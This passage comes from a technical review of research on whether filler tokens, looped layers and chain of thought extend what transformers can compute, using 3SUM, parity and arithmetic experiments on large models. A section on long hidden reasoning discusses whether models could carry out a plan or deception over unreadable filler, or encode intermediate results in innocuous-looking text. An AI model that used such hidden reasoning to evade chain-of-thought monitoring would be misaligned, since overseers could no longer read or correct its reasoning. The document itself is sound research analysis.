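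- adding numbers modulo 7 (and, in a second version, modulo 2);
- composing shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle can be any rearrangement;
- squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime;
- evaluating a random circuit.

For each task, the researchers compared three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned only from the final answer. In the second, it wrote the intermediate results as a chain of thought. In the third, which they call "hint", the model had to predict the intermediate results at the positions of the input, but these never became part of the text. The hint condition is important because a chain of thought also provides dense supervision, which might make a task easier to learn even if the model gained no extra steps.

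On the shuffling task, models without a written chain mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers, while chain of thought solved it well. On repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, chain of thought also did better than hints, especially in models with few layers. In principle, a single layer is enough to do repeated squaring with a chain. Shallow models could learn modular addition from hints as long as the inputs were not too long, as expected for a problem in TC0. Dense supervision therefore does not replace written steps on the harder tasks.

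The chain-of-thought scores measure something slightly different from the other scores. To save computing time, the researchers gave the model the correct chain up to each point and checked whether it predicted every next token correctly. One wrong token counts as a failure, but the model does not have to generate its own chain.

The repeated-squaring task is also easier to parallelise than its name suggests. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method is much faster than doing the squarings one by one, but only for certain large moduli. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version does not meet the technical conditions. With a prime *p*, one can reduce the exponent modulo *p* − 1. For example, squaring 3 five times gives 3^32. Since 32 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 6, 3^32 is the same as 3² modulo 7, which is 2. The failure of models without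 a chain on this task therefore shows only that they did not find the shortcut.

None of the conditions used dots. Li and colleagues suggest that their theory explains why dots did not help in the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues. But a limit on how serial depth grows with input length does not by itself explain why models with dozens of layers failed on word problems that take only a handful of steps.

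### Replacing the chain with filler

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to filler. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a model's chain of thought with dots or a copy of the question, the model has to answer in one pass, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

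The main test uses the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Given a sequence of these, the model must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole sequence. On long sequences, the best possible accuracy is no better than guessing, or 1 in 60. If the model's precision grows with log *n*, this result, like the others on shuffling, depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

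He and colleagues trained small transformers, most with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models with a chain solved every length. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance, even in models further trained with reinforcement learning. Among models trained to write a fixed number of steps, only those with one step per rearrangement solved the task.

Erasing the chain gives weaker evidence than it appears to, because accuracy also fell to guessing on easier versions of the task, where the ceiling is higher and theory does not require such a large drop. A model that has always relied on its chain may never have learned to use its layers without it. Better evidence comes from models trained without a chain from the start. They did well on short sequences and collapsed on longer ones, and models with more layers collapsed at greater lengths. This would be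 expected if each model could fit only a limited number of rearrangements into its layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* reports a similar pattern for finite-state tasks: the depth needed to learn them grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length, as the merging method predicts. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews these experiments and treats them as a sign that such growth may be necessary for training, as well as sufficient.

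He and colleagues also gave the rearrangement task, described in ordinary words, to openly available reasoning models. Without their chains of thought, these models scored no better than guessing, and chains of limited length helped less as the sequences grew. On the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. The ceiling for those problems is unknown, so the drop could come from a lack of serial steps or from the unfamiliarity of answering without reasoning.

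### Repeating the layers

Another way to get more depth is to run some of the layers several times, which is called looping. The output vectors of a block of layers become the input to the same block, so the model needs no additional parameters. Unlike writing a token, looping passes back the full vector at every position, so computation can continue at all positions in parallel.

Looping adds depth to a transformer's computation, whereas filler tokens add only width. Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved that a fixed-depth transformer with filler tokens has exactly the power of TC0, also studied the two combined. They showed that with polynomially many filler tokens and on the order of (log *n*)^*d* loops, where *n* is the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC^*d*, for any whole number *d* of at least 1. TC^*d* circuits use the same gates as TC0 circuits, but their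 depth can grow as (log *n*)^*d*.

With *d* = 1, this already covers route-finding. In a network of 128 towns connected by one-way roads, one filler token for each triple of towns could check whether a route runs from the first town to the third through the second. The first round of checks finds all routes of up to two roads, the second up to four, and the seventh up to 128. The method needs about two million tokens but only seven rounds. Unlike 3SUM, which needs only extra room, and tracking shuffles, which needs only extra depth, this method needs both.

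Letting *d* be any whole number gives all of NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve efficiently. Filler tokens combined with a modest number of loops can therefore solve every problem in NC, but they cannot evaluate general circuits unless NC equals P. A long chain of thought can evaluate such circuits, but it has to produce its tokens one after another.

The three methods compare as follows for the five objects, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ.

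| Method | What *n* shuffles require |
|---|---|
| Dots, fixed number of layers | More than any polynomial number of dots |
| Looped layers | About log *n* loops |
| Chain of thought | More than about log *n* written steps; about *n* are enough |

A model can also combine loops with written reasoning, which shortens a long chain in a way that dots cannot. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a family of transformers that imitate a Turing machine partly in text and partly in loops. Compared with the same construction without loops, running the layers *L* times reduces both the number of written tokens and the length of text the model has to keep in view by a factor of *L*. The Turing machine's memory limits the number of loops, but within that limit, ten loops reduce a chain of 10,000 tokens to about 1,000.

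These results describe what a model could compute. Merrill and Sabharwal leave to future experiments the question of whether filler and looping together would improve real models on hard reasoning tasks.

### Long hidden reasoning

Pfau and colleagues presented their results as a reason for concern, because nobody can judge a computation over dots by reading the text. But if a long series of steps has to pass through written text, as Korbak and colleagues argue, the 3SUM experiments are also evidence against long hidden reasoning, because even a model specially trained to use dots gained only parallel computation. That training also relied on carefully prepared examples and extra position information.

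The argument is sound for dots and for reasoning that is long compared with the number of layers. One reply is that GPT-3 already had 96 layers, and a plan or a deception might require far fewer than 96 successive steps. With merging, the same number of layers can handle more steps if the problem has few possible states. The trained models that He and colleagues tested fell far short of what is theoretically possible, but the gap could narrow.

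Dots can also reduce the number of layers each step needs. Suppose a step takes five layers when the model does all the work at one position, but three when it spreads the work over many dots. A model with 96 layers could then chain 32 such steps instead of 19. The number of layers still limits how many steps the model can chain, but filler can raise accuracy on problems whose steps depend on one another. Brauer and colleagues found gains on short chains of equations, in which the model has to work out one variable before the next. This advantage ends once a step fits into a single layer.

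A model can also turn some serial reasoning into parallel reasoning by preparing for every outcome. If the first step has ten possible results, one group of dots can carry out the second step for each of them, and a later layer can select the right one. For longer chains, whether this is practical depends on the number of possible intermediate results. Five objects have only 120 arrangements, and the rules remain small enough to merge. In an argument or a plan, the next step may depend on any of a vast number of intermediate conclusions, so preparing for all of them quickly becomes impossible.

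Even when a problem has few enough steps to fit within the model's layers, the knowledge it requires may be stored in the wrong ones. To work out when a politician's wife was born, a model first has to identify her and then find her date of birth. If the layers that can look up the date come before the ones that identify her, the model identifies her too late to use them. Dots do not help, because they go through the same layers in the same order. Writing her name does help, because the model can then look up the date on its next pass.

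The limit applies only to text that carries no information about the computation. If a model encoded intermediate results in the wording of ordinary-looking sentences, those sentences would work like any other chain of thought, and the model could reason for as long as it kept writing. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* show that the answer to a long serial problem must depend on what the chain contains, but they do not require that a person could understand the chain.

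## Why the model learned only from parallel worked solutions

A small transformer has the capacity to solve 3SUM with dots, but training still has to find parameters that do it. Pfau and colleagues trained one on three kinds of data. It learned to use the dots when half of its examples contained parallel worked solutions, in which every step can be computed from the input alone. It did not learn to use them when trained without worked solutions, and it failed in almost every run when the worked solutions were instance-adaptive, meaning that later steps depend on earlier results.

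### Three kinds of training data

All three experiments used three-digit tuples, and each tested the model on problems with dots.

| Training data | Length of the lists | Passes through the data | Accuracy with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half dots, half parallel solutions | Up to 12 | 5 | 100% at length 12 |
| Dots only | 14 | 5 | About 71% in all three runs |
| Half dots, half instance-adaptive solutions | 10, 12 and 14 | 10 | No better than immediate answers in eight of nine runs, above 95% in one |

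At length 14, a score of 71% is probably only slightly better than always answering True. A model trained on parallel solutions at the same length scored 98% even after the researchers removed 40% of its dots.

The two unsuccessful kinds of data gave the model more practice with dots than the parallel solutions did. If each training set had the usual 10 million problems, the model trained with parallel solutions saw 25 million examples with dots over its five passes, while the other two models each saw 50 million. The parallel solutions themselves contained something that the other data lacked.

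The one successful run with instance-adaptive solutions, at length 10, still scored 93.0% with a tenth of its dots, or about ten dots for a list with 45 pairs. If each dot had handled one pair in alphabetical order, the dots would have covered little more than a third of the triples, and accuracy would have been around 65%. The model must therefore have done most of its search at the positions of the tuples, and had in effect learned to answer almost immediately.

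One would expect this to happen occasionally at length 10, because the small model can learn lists of six without dots but fails on lists of 12. At a length in between, a lucky starting point may be enough. All the runs at lengths 12 and 14 did no better than immediate answers.

### Checking one digit at a time

The parallel solution lists the sum of every pair in a fixed order. The instance-adaptive solution works with triples and stops checking a triple as soon as the digits in one position don't sum to zero modulo 10. For the list A15 B75 C22 D13, it first looks for triples whose first digits sum to zero modulo 10.

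| Triple | First digits | Second digits | Written out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, which gives 0 | 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which gives 2 | Yes |
| A, B, D | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 | Not checked | No |
| A, C, D | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | Not checked | No |
| B, C, D | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, which gives 0 | 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, which gives 0 | Yes |

The written solution contains only the two triples that pass the first check. Each entry names the triple, copies its tuples and gives the sum of the second digits. The first entry is "A B C 15 75 22 2", which fails because the sum is 2 rather than 0. The second is "B C D 75 22 13 0", where the 0 means the answer is True. With three-digit tuples, the solution checks the third digits only if the second digits also sum to zero.

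Pfau and colleagues chose this format because it resembles the way people reason. A person solving the problem by hand would also drop a triple after the first failed digit. In most text that a language model learns from, what the writer does next likewise depends on the result just reached.

### Why a dot cannot wait for a result

If a model followed the same procedure over dots, with seven dots for each written entry, the eighth dot would have to stand for B, the first letter of the second entry. But B is correct only because A, B, D and A, C, D both failed the first check. If A, B, D had passed, the eighth dot would have to stand for A instead.

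A model that writes out its solution can work out what to write next from the text so far. It reads that the last entry was A, B, C, finds the next triple that passes, and writes "B". When the model uses dots instead, the last entry exists only in hidden vectors, so each step that depends on another takes at least one layer, and the model has only four.

The written solutions are much longer than that. About one triple in ten passes the first check, so the solution for a random list of 14 tuples has about 36 entries, each starting where the previous one ended. A four-layer model cannot work through such a chain one entry at a time.

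In 3SUM, adding one set of digits does not depend on the result for another. The second digits of a triple have a sum whether or not the first digits cancel, so a model could add all the digits of all the triples at once. Skipping triples whose first digits don't cancel shortens a written solution but has no benefit when the model uses dots. A model trained on worked solutions that skip triples would therefore have to learn a different procedure from the one in those solutions.

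Even that change might not be enough. A list of 14 has 364 triples, and the model trained with parallel solutions at that length had only 184 dots. If the instance-adaptive runs had the same number, the model could not give every triple its own dot. It would also have to learn to add pairs and look up the third tuple, a method that never appears in the instance-adaptive text.

### How written sums could teach the dots

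Pfau and colleagues attribute the success of the parallel solutions to dense supervision, which means training provides a target at many intermediate positions as well as at the answer. In a parallel solution for 14 tuples, 91 of the tokens the model has to predict come from the pairs' results. If the model adds C and D incorrectly, the error appears at the position for C and D.

In an example with dots, the token after a dot is usually another dot, which the model soon learns to predict without doing any arithmetic. Only the True or False at the end depends on the sums. If the model gets that answer wrong, the label does not show which of the 91 pairs it got wrong or which dot should have handled that pair. The dots are also interchangeable at the start of training, so nothing favours one assignment of pairs to dots over another. The written solutions fix the assignment by always listing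 the pairs in the same order.

The two kinds of example share the same parameters, which suggests how a skill could pass from one to the other:

1. To predict the written sum for C and D, the model learns to attend to those two tuples from a particular position and to add their digits.
2. The sum does not depend on earlier entries. If dots replace those entries, the same attention and addition still work, provided that the model identifies the pair from the position.
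3. The written solution also marks completed pairs, so the search for the third tuple gets a target too, and the model can carry it over to the dots in the same way.
4. At the end of a row of dots, the model only has to learn to check whether any dot has found a match. One True or False label per problem may be enough for this last step.

With instance-adaptive solutions, the transfer fails at the second step. Position alone does not determine which triple comes next, so the model learns to depend on the letters and digits already in the text, which are missing when dots replace them.

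The experiments support parts of this account, but nobody has followed the whole process during training.

| Link in the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model learns to solve the problem from written sums | Tested: it also reached 100% on problems with written solutions |
| The final label alone is too weak | Partly tested: dots alone failed, but only at length 14 and with one set of training settings |
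| The model reuses the written procedure at the dots | Inferred, with some support from the numbers that Bharadwaj found at the dots of a similar model |
| The final label then teaches the model to collect the results | Inferred |

The third link is the least certain. The written solutions label each sum with its pair, so a model could rely on those labels instead of the position. It would then have to learn the positions separately for the dots. The extra position information that Pfau and colleagues supplied probably made this easier. The model may also have started from the written procedure and then changed it, since the test with the frozen model suggests that it did not simply copy the written layout.

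### Why a single label can be too little

Parity is a clear theoretical example of a problem that is easy to learn with intermediate targets and hard without them. The answer is 1 if a certain subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A model has to learn this from examples, without being told which bits are in the subset.

A nearly correct guess at the subset predicts the answer no better than a bad one. Suppose the subset has 16 bits and a model has found 15 of them. The missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity of the other 15 matches the answer exactly half the time, as does the parity of any other wrong subset. Training works by small improvements, but the model's predictions don't improve until it has the whole subset right.

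Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, restate an earlier theorem that makes this precise. It applies when the subset's size grows in proportion to the number of bits and the training method uses slightly inaccurate gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter. With a polynomial number of examples and training steps, such a method does essentially no better than guessing.

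Intermediate targets remove the obstacle by dividing the parity into steps of two bits. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple neural network can then learn the task with a polynomial number of examples and updates. Their proof uses the fact that each step is a polynomial of degree two. For bits with the values 0 and 1, the parity of two bits is

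$$x_1 \oplus x_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

There are also far fewer possibilities to search. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits from 30, but only 435 ways to choose two. If the first target is the parity of two of the 16 bits, the model can find that pair without any information about the other 14.

3SUM is similar but easier to learn. Its rule is the same for every list, and a model that finds some of the matches gets more answers right than one that finds none. Partial sums also help, because if the first two digits of a triple cancel, the chance that the triple matches rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. This may be why the small model can learn lists of six from the answers alone. The theorems on parity therefore make it plausible, but do not prove, that a single label is too weak a training signal at length 14.

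### Other differences between the worked solutions

Pfau and colleagues conclude that training on serial solutions does not help a model use dots to solve 3SUM. Their serial and parallel solutions differ in several ways besides whether the steps depend on one another, and any of these differences could have contributed to the failure.

Each position always holds the same pair in the parallel format, but its content varies from list to list in the instance-adaptive format. At length 14, one list may have 25 triples that pass the first check and another may have 48.

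Parallel solutions show the model how to use pair sums, which need only 91 positions for an input of length 14, while instance-adaptive solutions show it how to search through triples.

At length 14, a parallel solution has about 182 tokens. An instance-adaptive solution with 36 entries has about 250, because each entry takes at least seven tokens. The researchers removed the longest 5% of the sequences to save computing time, so the model saw fewer lists in which many triples pass the first check.

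The instance-adaptive runs had ten training passes, a number that Pfau and colleagues call arbitrary, while the parallel runs had five. The extra passes gave the instance-adaptive runs an advantage, but they may still have needed more.

A cleaner experiment would change only the order of the pair sums, keeping the sums themselves, the method and the length the same in both conditions. For example, one set of solutions could list the pairs alphabetically and another could sort them by their sums. In the second set, position would no longer determine which pair comes next. If dots still helped with the second set, a fixed order would not be essential.

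Some of what models learned from instance-adaptive solutions did transfer. For lists of eight tuples, models trained on both these serial solutions and immediate answers gave better immediate answers than models trained on immediate answers alone. The serial solutions evidently taught them something useful, perhaps how to add digits modulo 10, but did not teach them how to divide the work among dots.

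### Targets at the filler positions

Pfau and colleagues write that dense supervision of filler tokens is impossible because the hidden computation is unrelated to the text at those positions. This is true when the only training target is the next token of the text, but a researcher can give a model a dot as input and train it on a different target at that position.

London and Kanade trained small transformers to compute the parity of all the bits in a string, with no secret subset to find. The strings were 20 to 300 bits long. When the models learned only from the final answer, none did better than guessing at any length, with or without pause tokens. The researchers therefore added targets, which they call hints.

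The input was a string of *n* bits followed by *n* pause tokens. The target at the *j*-th pause was the output of the *j*-th gate in the threshold circuit for parity, which was 1 if the string contained at least *j* ones and 0 otherwise. Each target depends only on the input, and the model still read only pause tokens at those positions. It learned parity with these targets, so it did not need to transfer the skill from written examples.

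The comparison with the model that had no pause tokens is less clear. In that model, only the last position can count all the ones, so the model could not use the same hints. Its target at each bit was the parity of the string up to that point. At the 50th bit, it had to compute the parity of 50 bits without access to the correct parity of the first 49. Its accuracy had fallen to chance by 100-bit strings. Pause tokens helped partly because they added positions with access to the whole string, and partly because those positions made easier targets possible.

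A third model had no causal mask and no pause tokens. It received the same hints as the model with pauses, at the positions of the input bits, and stayed nearly perfect until the strings reached 200 bits. The model with pauses did even better. Because both models had the same targets, this comparison is stronger evidence that the additional positions themselves help.

### Removing written steps in stages

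Huang and colleagues started with written steps and replaced them with filler in stages. Their task is to compute the parity of a secret subset of *k* bits. The written steps form a tree. They give the parities of pairs of bits, then combine those results in pairs until one value remains. For a subset of 16 bits, the tree has levels of eight, four, two and one results, or 15 in total.

| Stage | Results replaced by filler | Results that still have targets |
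|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 (the answer) |

Each intermediate position has a target early in training, but loses it once zeros replace the result there. In an experiment with 30 input bits and four layers, the model's error jumped at the start of each new stage and then quickly returned to nearly zero. By the end, the model solved every validation problem with only filler between the input and the answer. Its attention showed that each layer was computing one level of the tree.

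The higher levels of this tree depend on the lower ones, so the written steps are not strictly parallel. But the tree is only four levels deep, and the model has four layers. Filler tokens can replace written steps that depend on one another if the longest chain of dependent steps is short enough for the model's layers to compute.

Huang and colleagues also proved that this kind of training works with a number of examples polynomial in the input length. The proof applies to a simplified transformer. The researchers set by hand which layer handles which level of the tree, use a mask to prevent each position from attending to its own level or a higher one, and round the attention parameters to whole numbers after every update. The model still has to find the secret bits, but an ordinary transformer would also have to learn which layer handles which level.

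A longer serial chain can also lead to a parallel solution. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add as many as 25 numbers modulo *n*. The written solution gives the running total after every number, so each step depends on the last. Models trained only on the final total failed. For other models, the researchers started with the full written solution and removed the running totals one at a time, from the beginning, until only the answer remained. Many of these models learned to answer immediately with more than 95% accuracy.

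Training on serial text led these models to a parallel shortcut, which is what the 3SUM model would have had to learn. They did not do this by moving each written step into its own layer. Most of them had four layers, and in some runs one layer was enough. With the total number of parameters held roughly constant, wider models succeeded more often than deeper ones.

The shortcuts were less reliable than the written solutions. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested the models on sequences whose numbers tended towards certain totals, far fewer of the models without written steps kept their accuracy than of those with them. In two examples they plot, this accuracy declined gradually as the written steps disappeared.

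These experiments removed the written steps instead of replacing them with dots, so they do not test filler directly. But they weaken the idea that a model can never learn a parallel method from serial text. The running totals have a fixed order, as the pair sums do, and training removes them one at a time. The 3SUM model trained on instance-adaptive solutions had neither advantage. Its training data contained only complete solutions and rows of dots.

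Gradual removal in a set order may not be necessary. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on a single mixture of solutions of every length, from the full list of totals to none, with a token specifying the length. The models learned both to write the full solution and to answer immediately. Training on a similar mixture for 3SUM, in which dots replace a varying share of the instance-adaptive text, would show whether the missing intermediate lengths were the problem.

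### Training without intermediate targets

In all these successes, the model had targets for intermediate results at some point in its training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that Qwen3-235B, an open pretrained model with 235 billion parameters that had no such targets, benefits from filler only in a narrow range of settings.

In the first set of experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of its own attempts. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, which was to multiply two four-digit numbers, and received a reward when the product was exactly right. The training signal applied only to the answer tokens, so the filler positions had no targets. Training could still change the hidden vectors at those positions indirectly, because the answer depends on them.

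The model's accuracy on multiplication without examples in the prompt rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but filler did not help it afterwards. On 10,000 test problems, it scored 73.62% with random numbers as filler and 73.19% without filler, a difference well within chance. That large test covered only random numbers, and the result may not hold equally for other kinds of filler. In a comparison of those, counting raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points and the names of the NATO alphabet lowered it by 1.7.

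In the second set of experiments, Qwen3-235B trained on arithmetic answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a model that benefits from filler. Opus 4.5 had written counting or dots before each answer. In some runs, Qwen3-235B had to predict every token, so the target at each filler position was the next number or dot. In others, it had to predict only the answer, so the filler positions had no target. In both cases, the targets included none of the arithmetic that Opus 4.5 carried out in its hidden vectors. Qwen3-235B learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler.

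Both results fit the explanation from 3SUM that a label at the end and a row of predictable tokens give a model too little to learn from. They are weaker evidence than the small experiments because no condition succeeded that could serve as a comparison. If a run with partial products as targets at the filler positions had produced a lasting benefit, the lack of intermediate targets would be the likely reason the other runs failed.

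London and Kanade describe an earlier study, *Think Before You Speak* (2023) by Sachin Goyal and colleagues, that pretrained a transformer to use up to 50 pause tokens before responding. The model improved on several language and mathematics tests, including GSM8K. Ordinary text does not show what a model should compute during a pause, so worked solutions written for the purpose may not be the only way to learn. However, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, standard models given pause tokens only during testing did not get this benefit.

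Pretraining has more varied targets than the 3SUM experiments. Its billions of sentences may include many passages that work like a parallel solution, such as a table in which each entry follows from the heading and the row. Pfau and colleagues left open how common such text is. They expected large models to begin using filler if ordinary text contained enough such passages and if enough problems in ordinary language could be solved in parallel.

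## Filler tokens in large pretrained models

Researchers can easily test whether filler makes a finished model more accurate, though they can't easily check whether ordinary text meets the conditions that Pfau and colleagues set in 2024 for large models to begin using filler. In two studies from July 2026, researchers tested a total of 16 large models. Many did better with filler, apparently without special training, whereas most of the models that researchers tested in 2023 did not.

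The newer results are harder to interpret than those on 3SUM. Some of the largest gains occur on problems whose steps depend on one another, and some gains remain even when the filler has no access to the question.

### Four tasks on two open models

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Both have about 60 layers, and neither had gone through reinforcement learning to produce chains of thought. Every prompt contained five solved examples with filler, followed by the question, more filler and the word "Answer:". The models had to reply with only the answer. The table shows their accuracy without and with filler.

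| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2 · bec − 21, what is 2 · cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

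Kimi K2 received an easier version of the equations than DeepSeek V3, so their scores on that task are not comparable. Filler had its clearest effect on the equations, with a significant gain at every filler length tested. On two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points, but filler changed a much larger share of its answers. With counting as the filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, while others went from right to wrong.

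Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, and with them accuracy on one-fact addition levelled off about ten points lower. DeepSeek V3 reached its 72% accuracy on that task with anything from 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. Across the tasks, the gains stopped growing and then shrank once the filler became very long.

Size alone does not produce the effect. Qwen 3 480B, a model of similar size, improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

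Filler also helps a model trained to reason in writing. With its written reasoning suppressed, Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2, improved with filler from 39% to 48% on two-fact addition and from 31% to 46% on equations. It could also write the filler itself. On equations, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. Counting takes about two tokens per number, so it also gave the model more positions than the dots did. These scores cover only the 71% of attempts in which the model followed the format, so the comparison could favour one condition if the model skipped the filler more often on certain problems.

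Ryan Greenblatt had already found gains in commercial models. As Brauer and colleagues report, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

Large models have therefore begun to use filler, as Pfau and colleagues thought they might. Neither study traced the ability to the training data, so it is still unknown whether the models learned it from parallel passages in ordinary text.

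### Thirteen models on arithmetic

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* compares 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on evaluating nested expressions like ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, but with five to seven operations. Each prompt included ten solved examples. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, or about 200 tokens.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
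|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
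| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

With 1,000 problems per task, a difference of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance when accuracy is near 50%. Opus 4.5 clearly gained on both tasks. GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B gained on neither, although other kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B in some settings. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve.

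The asterisks mark Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, whose scores are less reliable. For the other models, the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply themselves, including the filler and the word "Answer:", so the model couldn't reason in writing first. The companies' interfaces don't allow this for the three marked models, which sometimes wrote out their reasoning despite the instructions. The researchers discarded those replies. Since models tend to reason in writing on harder problems, the remaining problems were probably easier than average.

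Discarding replies that contain reasoning matters most for Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on nested arithmetic, the largest in the table. With counting filler, the model wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time, so its score of 91.7% comes from roughly a tenth of the problems. This selection can distort scores. Opus 4.5, for example, scored 67.4% when it was free to reason and the researchers discarded the replies in which it did, but 57.0% when they wrote the start of each reply for it.

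The results on the two tasks partly fit the idea that filler helps with parallel work. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 independent products of single digits, whereas a nested expression has to be evaluated from the inside out. With filler, four of the seven open models scored at least three points higher on multiplication, and none clearly gained on nested expressions. However, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also gained on nested expressions. Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nine points despite starting from a lower score than DeepSeek V3.2, so weakness at the task may not fully explain why filler didn't help the open models.

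Neither of the two July studies covers models released since then, which may behave differently.

### What the filler positions contain

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the filler positions to test whether their models calculate there. In two-fact addition, the question about tungsten and carbon requires their atomic numbers, 74 and 6, and then the sum, 80. The first number was easiest to read in the first few filler positions, the second appeared later in the row, and the sum appeared just before the answer.

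Researchers examined the correct answers DeepSeek V3 gave with ten dots to find the position and layer at which each value most often ranked first among all numbers.

| Value | Best position | Layer | Share of examples in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

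The two numbers appear at different positions but at almost the same depth, and the sum appears in a later layer, as we would expect if the model looked up both facts in parallel and then combined them. Without filler, the model has to hold both numbers at the end of the prompt, where they are harder to read and not clearly separated. However, the logit lens shows only where a value becomes readable, and the model may compute it earlier. The first number is also clearest at the label, which is a word in the prompt, not a dot.

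When the model answered incorrectly, it had usually found both facts but failed to add them: both numbers were still present, but the sum was missing.

The researchers compared 500 equation problems in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and written reasoning. In the table's example, the chain's values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Without filler, these values appeared at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The dots therefore seem to spread the model's ordinary single pass over more positions rather than act as a silent version of its written steps. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers only one task.

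### Moving filler between questions

Values that can be read from the filler positions might not affect the answer. To test whether they do, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values stored at those positions with ones from another prompt. Later positions use these stored keys and values through attention.

Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another asks the same about Elizabeth I. Mozart died at 35 and Elizabeth at 69, so the answers are 128 and 162. If the model uses information stored in the filler tokens' vectors, replacing the first prompt's filler vectors with the second's should make the model more likely to answer 162 to the first prompt.

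Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the transplant raised the other prompt's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the other prompt's answer rose from about 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. More often, the transplant produced an answer that was wrong for both prompts.

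Complete swaps may be rare because the transplant leaves the original question in place, where the answer position can still attend to it. The results show that the filler influences the answer, but they don't show that the answer depends only on the filler.

In a more precise test on two-fact addition, the two prompts differed only in the first number. With 50 dots, the researchers identified 12 positions where the logit lens could often read that number. Transplanting only those positions had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler region, and transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

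### Gains on problems with dependent steps

Filler doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. This is consistent with the limit on depth, because the chain in the example has four operations and a model with about 60 layers can do them in a single pass. DeepSeek V3 already solved almost a third of these problems without filler.

There are several ways in which extra positions could help with such a short chain:

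- The prompts include variables that have nothing to do with the answer, and the model could search for the relevant definitions at many positions at once.
- The variable that the question asks about comes last, like the shift in 2SUM-Transform, so most earlier positions have no information about which values matter.
- Parallel work could let the model finish each step in fewer layers, a possibility that *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* also raises.

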